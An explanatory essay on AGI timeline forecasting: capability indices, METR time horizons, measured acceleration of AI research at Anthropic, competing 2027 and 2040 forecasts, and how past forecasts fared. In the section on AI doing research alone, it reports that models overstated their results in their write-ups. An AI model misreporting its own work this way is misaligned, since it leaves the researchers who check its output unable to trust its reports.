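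Epoch AI's Capabilities Index places models evaluated on different tests on one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty. This is possible because many models have been evaluated on several of the same tests. If model B outscores model A on an old test, and model C outscores B on a newer one, the index can rank C above A even though the two were never evaluated on the same test.

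The index is better than any single test for judging whether progress is speeding up, but it can't show by itself when AGI will arrive. No score on it corresponds to human level, and a gain of ten points may not take the same work at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Some forecasters therefore convert index scores into METR horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports one such conversion, which gives the best model on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still what it was for GPT-5, METR's estimate of a work week for the 50% horizon implies an 80% horizon of only about seven hours. The two figures may describe different models, but the conversion probably also adds error.

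### AGI as a percentage

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-tested psychological model of human intelligence, and adapt tests of each for AI. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

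| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

If the total score keeps rising at the rate it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it will reach 100% in early 2029. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months. But 23 of those points are for storing memories, retrieving them, and speed. These three abilities did not improve at all between the two models, so their trends never reach 100% when extended separately.

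The points measure breadth of ability, not effort, so the 57% is not the share of the work that developers have done. Giving each ability 10 points was a choice about what general intelligence consists of, not an estimate of whether a model that can form lasting memories is harder to build than one that can read. One discovery might supply all 10 memory points, or researchers might spend twenty years on them.

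Adding up the points also lets strengths offset weaknesses. An assistant that is perfect at mathematics but cannot remember last week is not halfway to being a good employee. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the results with geometric means, which multiply the scores together before taking a root, so one very low score pulls the result down. GPT-4 scored 100% on four parts of general knowledge and zero on the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average for general knowledge is 80%, but its geometric mean is 6.3%. This method keeps strengths from hiding a weakness, but the result depends heavily on the value that replaces a zero. A true geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so the 6.3% implies that the zero counted as about one part in a million. Had it counted as 1%, the result would have been 40%.

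*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different problem. The definition leaves out the ability to act independently, and it doesn't specify whether a model qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it. An AI could therefore score 100% and still be unable to hold a job, which matters to anyone whose target is paid work.

### From test scores to dependable work

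A model that can do something may not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from November, tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

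Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a job has 50 elementary steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and any mistake ruins it, the chance of finishing is 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%. Real agents do better because they can notice and correct mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues cite the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons horizons have grown.

Kelly's team also chose questions on which models fail. At least one of five models had to get each original question wrong at least once in four attempts, and the failure had to look absurd to a person. The scores therefore do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a more extreme weakness using 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions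 in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%.

Weak vision lowers time horizons too. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or two to two and a half years if each doubling takes 135 days. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, so vision may be only a few years behind software. A forecast of AI that can do every kind of cognitive work should use the horizon of the slowest field, not that of software.

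Even within software, passing a test is easier than producing usable work. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real requests for changes to existing programs. Its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, they found none that a project could accept without changes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which most resembles real work, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. METR acknowledges that models do worse on messy tasks. Its human times probably inflate the horizons further, because the people it timed were new to the projects and took longer than regular staff would.

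Models have improved greatly since then, but the gap remains. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A computer cannot check the answers in either task, which makes it hard to train models on them.

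The best evidence from actual work comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving running models. This puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's internal work at around two or three hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. Human help also makes it harder to define success. In earlier OpenAI data, covered in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

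Naam makes the comparison at 80% success, where the gap is wider. His ratios imply that the internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. A work-month is 9.7 doublings from 12 minutes. If the horizon starts at 12 minutes in September 2026 and doubles every 135 days, models would reach a work-month in the spring of 2030 instead of mid-2028. That delay is modest given the large difference in starting points, but the estimate assumes that the internal horizon doubles as fast as METR's. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October.

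He also lists objections to his argument, among them that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The second could matter a great deal, because if 15% of the tasks had no solution, a model would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would look very short however capable it was. The record of slow growth also covers only four months, about one doubling at METR's latest rate, and researchers may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved.

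## What happens to the forecast when AI speeds up AI research

AI agents can speed up research even when they can't finish a project alone. If they write the code and run the experiments, the people directing them can try more ideas in a month, and the better models that result are more useful for the next round of research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that AI companies plan "to automate the AI research first so they can go faster". Forecasts that extend a steady trend in computing power or time horizons leave out this feedback. In forecasts that include it, the rate of progress depends on how much of the gap developers have already closed.

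### A small model of the feedback

Say AGI is 50 years away at today's rate, so that researchers close 2% of the gap each year. Let x be the share of the gap they have closed, and let AI multiply the speed of research by M^x, where M is the speed-up on the day the gap closes. If M is 10, research runs at 3.2 times today's speed at the halfway point and at ten times today's speed at the end. The wait is

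T = 50 × ∫₀¹ M^(−x) dx = 50 × (1 − 1/M) ÷ ln M

which comes to 19.5 years. The first half of the gap takes almost 15 of those years and the second half less than five.

This makes the feedback easy to underestimate while it is building up. After ten years in the model, researchers have closed 27% of the gap and are working 1.85 times as fast as at the start. AGI arrives nine and a half years later, but someone who assumed the pace would stay constant from year ten would expect it to take another 20 years.

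Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so the last step to AGI may take D times as much research as a step of the same size takes today. This reduces the speed-up, and progress is then (M ÷ D)^x times as fast as it is today.

Computing power is another limit, because researchers have to test their ideas, and thinking ten times faster does not give them ten times as many chips. Economists often describe such cases with a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power. If labour and experiments matter equally,

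research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so ten times the labour with no extra computing power gives only √10, or about 3.2, times the output.

| Assumptions | Speed at the end, relative to today | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1 | 50 years |
| AI makes labour 10 times as productive by the end | 10 | 20 years |
| The same, but experiments matter as much as labour | 3.2 | 30 years |
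| The same, and ideas become 3.2 times harder to find | 1 | 50 years |
| The same, but ideas become 10 times harder to find | 0.32 | 94 years |

In the fourth row, AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but AGI still takes 50 years. Without AI's help it would have taken 94, but that help only makes up for the rising difficulty. A forecaster therefore needs to know more than how useful AI is to researchers. The best evidence would be a measurement of whether AI is improving faster than before.

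### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt at such a measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project took a little over eleven weeks and the equivalent of two or three full-time METR employees. The team interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

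The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how it relates to real-world ability.

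When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. Depending on the figure used, a level of ability that was ten years away at the old rate would be 5.3 years away at 1.9 times that rate, 7.1 years at 1.4 times or 9.1 years at 1.1 times.

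These figures also assume that the new rate will last, and METR had only about a year of data on it. If Anthropic had made a single jump worth an extra year of progress and then returned to its old pace, a ten-year wait would have shrunk to nine years instead of about five. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, since adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who track only public models would have had trouble seeing the change.

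METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

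Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks. Leaving out the bottleneck analysis is especially unfortunate because anyone extending the trend relies on METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

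METR has been somewhat willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, whose biological anchors many forecasters used in 2020, now works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation adds one assumption at a time.

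| What speeds up | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is right and AI is the main cause | 2 times |
| Improvement in algorithms | Training compute grows no faster than before | 2–3 times |
| Researchers' labour, at the start | Labour and experiments matter equally | 4–9 times |
| Researchers' labour, now | Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster | About 10 times |

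Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the two. If algorithms supplied half of past growth and compute the other half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it AI caused.

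The square-root formula above converts a speedup in algorithmic progress into the labour needed to produce it. With no extra computing power for experiments, doubling research output takes 2² = 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Cotra chose equal weights for simplicity, and the answer is very sensitive to them. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must be 2.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 3.7 times as productive if its exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, but 21 times as productive if its exponent is 0.3.

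Cotra's last step allows for the months of fast progress already past. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old pace, so the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate. She guesses that the four- to ninefold figure has become roughly tenfold, and says substantially more or less is plausible. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to a researcher with a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

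Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate, but such reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the questions, and noted that people answer questions of this kind unreliably. Thomas Kwa, in a July item among METR's *Notes*, started instead from something Anthropic can count. The company says its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make the company's researchers more than twice as productive. For instance, if coding has an exponent of one-third in a Cobb–Douglas function, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. Kwa's figure does not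 contradict Cotra's, because it is a lower bound from four months earlier and leaves out other kinds of help.

The tenfold figure also depends on METR's larger estimate. Starting from 1.4 instead and crediting AI with 80% of the increase gives an overall speed-up of 1.32. If algorithms supplied half of past growth, they would need to improve 1.64 times as fast to produce that speed-up. That would take 1.64² ≈ 2.7 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

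If Cotra is right about the present, the next question is whether the speed-up will keep growing. Simply extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", according to the subtitle of her post. She calls this extrapolation naive, but thinks METR's report is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI, rather than extra computing power, plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic stated in a filing in early November that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

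### Why the AI Futures Project expects 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The main milestone it forecasts is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. All the project's forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call this "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) because it would outperform the best human experts at virtually every task. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

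SAR is a much narrower target than TED-AI. It needs to be superhuman only at AI research, so it could arrive while AI was still worse than good professionals in other fields. The project still expects TED-AI to follow soon after, because SAR would do the research that leads to it.

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9. 80% of that increase is 0.72, and adding this to the original rate of 1 gives about 1.7. They then estimate the date of SAR in several ways.

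| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the project's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

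The first four methods would still give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028 even if automation sped up research no more than it does now, because recent progress has been so fast. The full model includes further automation, which is one reason it gives the earliest date. That date moved later when the team also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the runs that met this requirement were accelerating less sharply.

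The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them rely on Anthropic's own data, METR's estimate or both. An error in either could move several dates at once. The full model's result also assumes the 1.7 figure is exact, although METR would not be surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before.

The project's own model had not predicted anything like this. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Others had also expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A surprise on this scale can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement is. If a forecaster starts at 4% and thinks METR's result is five times likelier when the speed-up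 really is that large, she should raise her estimate only to

0.04 × 5 ÷ (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 17%

Lifland and colleagues changed their view much more than that because they concluded that their model was at fault. They looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find it, it's hard to know whether a corrected model would also give 2027.

### Later, then earlier: Kokotajlo's dates

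During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later. When he and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, his own median for AGI was 2028, a year later than in the scenario. By November 2025, it was around 2030. The project's update for the first quarter of 2026 moved his median for an "automated coder", AI that could replace a company's human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and in November he joined his colleagues in expecting it in 2027.

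| Date of forecast | Target | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median of 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 |

The dates in the right-hand column are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series. An automated coder only has to program, whereas SAR also has to choose good research questions and interpret the results, so it should arrive later. In August, Kokotajlo gave about the same date for SAR as he had given for the automated coder a few months earlier, which means he had come to expect faster progress. His 2025 dates were for AGI, which is a broader target still.

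He shouldn't be faulted for revising his forecast in response to new evidence, but the revisions were large. He moved his date later by about two years over seven months, and since August he has moved it earlier by more than a year, even though he was following the subject full-time throughout.

### Erdil's doubts about software alone

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the November forecasts with Kokotajlo on a podcast. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

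They disagree mainly about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use them. Each improvement speeds up the search for the next, and developers might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks there is too little evidence to expect it. On the podcast, he put the chance at 10–20% over the next three years.

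A simple calculation shows why such different views can fit the same evidence. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the amount of AI labour. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before. If research depends only on labour, each doubling takes 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8 times as long as the last, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take four and a half years. If experiments matter as much as labour, twice the labour gives only √2 ≈ 1.41 times the research. Each doubling then takes 1.6 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 1.13 times as long as the last, and ten take over 18 years.

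Whether the feedback accelerates or fades depends on how much researchers need experiments. METR's public estimate does not settle this, because it measures the speed of progress while people still do much of the research and the stock of chips is growing quickly. Cotra's calculation gives experiments half the weight. This raises her estimate of the present speed-up, because labour must have grown enormously to have had such an effect, but it also makes a later explosion on fixed hardware less likely.

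Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50% because he thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Once that happens, he expects today's weaknesses, such as how much data models need in order to learn, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's probability is lower, but he still expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

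Erdil has also moved toward earlier dates. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a listing for a 2025 podcast with him, describes him as expecting AGI in 2045 or later and finding an intelligence explosion implausible. His current figures imply that an explosion is unusually likely in the next two years. He gives it a 20% chance by the end of 2028, or about 10% a year. If an explosion would soon lead to full automation, the chance of full automation has to fall to about 4% a year after 2028 for his median to be as late as 2040.

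His 20% was an ordinary estimate among specialists before the recent acceleration. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to imagine AI that outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed. With so few people, these medians are weak evidence, but they suggest that much of the disagreement is about whether AI will reach that level.

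### How well AI does research by itself

Nobody has yet shown that AI can pass that test, and the closest published trials went badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though already knowing of the human method made it much easier for them.

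Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

These failures are consistent with METR's finding, since METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions alone. Engineering takes much of a researcher's time, and agents that do it well can speed up a team whose members still choose the ideas and check the conclusions. The companies also have stronger internal models than the ones Epoch AI tested.

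The trials are harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would be five times as fast. To make the researcher ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly, or make the remaining work much quicker too. The researcher would then have to choose what to try and notice wrong results in a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. Some of Anthropic's researchers may manage this, but a model that exaggerates its own results gives them more to check.

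## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can't be checked yet, but the dates in many older forecasts have passed, and the best-known ones did badly. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create" (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In a 1958 paper, he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (cited in the reading list of the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*). Simon said in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", and Marvin Minsky, head of MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation (American Heritage, 2001).

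Minsky soon became bolder. According to *This week in The History of AI*, he told Life magazine in 1970 that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Darrach (1970), who wrote the Life article, asked other AI researchers about this forecast. Many thought it wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years". By 1982, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

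IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, so what Simon and Newell had predicted within ten years took 39. If Simon's twenty-year forecast for AGI were too short by the same factor, AGI would arrive in 2043, close to the dates in several recent surveys. One example isn't enough to justify correcting the AGI forecast this way, but it shows that something can still happen within decades of a forecast that was much too early.

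These predictions are famous partly because they were bold. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. His survey suggests that most computer scientists of the time rightly did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The typical researcher was thus far more cautious than Simon or Minsky.

### Is AGI always twenty years away?

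Platt's law also has a shorter version, in which AGI is always about twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested it on a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. They classed 62 of the 95 as expert predictions, and 21 of those (34%) put AGI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). If the dates had been spread evenly over the following 75 years, any ten-year window would have held about 13% of them, so the predictions did cluster around twenty years, although most fell outside that window.

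They also tested the idea that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is poor support for the idea.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' predictions, and like 15 older predictions that had already failed. The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others appeared on both sides of the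 comparison. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

The groups differed when Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. People probably choose to work on AGI because they expect it fairly soon, so their optimism doesn't necessarily come from knowing more.

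A forecast that stays at twenty years while AI changes can't contain much information about AI. The habit of predicting AGI in twenty years is therefore a reason to give such forecasts little weight, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away. The habit seems to be fading, since many prominent forecasts are now for two to ten years.

### Scoring the researchers' milestones

Forecasts can be checked against smaller achievements even though AGI does not yet exist. In June 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers had predicted dates for 32 specific tasks, and judged the overall picture "just right". By Alexander's count, six tasks were ahead of the median prediction and six were behind it. Only one result, AI's continued failure to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range the researchers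 had been 90% sure of. They had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

Alexander wrote that he would have been in awe of the researchers if AI Impacts had not repeated the survey in 2022. This time, AI completed nine tasks earlier than predicted and none later, and eight of the nine dates fell outside the 90% range. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and completed five of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker would arrive in 2027, although Alexander's judges agreed that one had existed since 2019.

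Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task. In both surveys, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. The surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the shift expected if respondents had given the same waits both times. If he is right, the 2016 group was lucky, because the medium-sounding tasks really were about six years away when it answered.

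The "just right" verdict also looks weaker now because nobody in 2023 could score the most distant predictions. The errors run in both directions and are much larger than they looked then. The 2016 researchers gave 2066 for a machine that proves theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, but AI systems were producing such results by 2026, forty years early. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but Erdil expects robots to do it at roughly human speed only in 2027.

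Alexander found similar problems with Metaculus forecasts. The forecast for the weaker version of AGI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and dropped again in April 2022. It barely changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. In 2023, he concluded that AGI forecasts are poor but better than nothing, and that society should plan for AI that can do anything humans can to arrive between 2033 and 2063. In 2026, he estimated a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, six years before that range begins, though this estimate was for an easier target.

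### The 2022 forecasting tournament

If AI researchers forecast badly because forecasting is not their job, people who are good at forecasting might do better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ended a month before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, tested this with 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how participants worked in teams for four months, tried to persuade each other, and could win prizes for well-argued reasons.

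The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on what they were asked to forecast, as other forecasters' did. They gave a median date of 2060, and AI experts 2046, for a single AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old video game. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, though only five AI experts answered. In a survey just after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely would exist by 2070.

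By 2025, some of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
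| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised. The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and raised all four scores together. If they amount to a single surprise, they are about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. Treating them as independent would raise that ratio to about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts' view of AI, but the lower ratio is probably nearer the truth.

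Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters' doubts about rapid change made their forecasts worse on AI but better elsewhere. For example, they expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. General skepticism about exciting technologies is therefore a reasonable starting point, even though it happened to fail for AI.

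Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula.

### From early 2025 to late 2026

More recent forecasts also tended to be too cautious. In his October 2026 review, Todd judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

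The largest errors were in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard problems with answers a computer can check. In 2025, Todd, who sits on the LEAP forecasting panel, predicted that the best AI score on it would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score actually reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

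The panel underestimated how fast time horizons would grow, forecasting as if the faster trend since 2024 would not last. In April 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos before the survey closed. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days requires one doubling every 216 days, almost exactly METR's long-run average. A doubling time of 129 days would have given about 5.9 hours, and Todd's prediction of 6 seems to have been close.

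The same panel forecast much slower growth after that. Its median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and even if it doubled only every 210 days, it would reach eight hours in about February 2027.

Todd says his own early forecasts were too low for a related reason. He was unsure whether the faster trend would continue, so he chose numbers about halfway between it and the old trend. He also forgot that raising a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as raising it from 10% to 20%.

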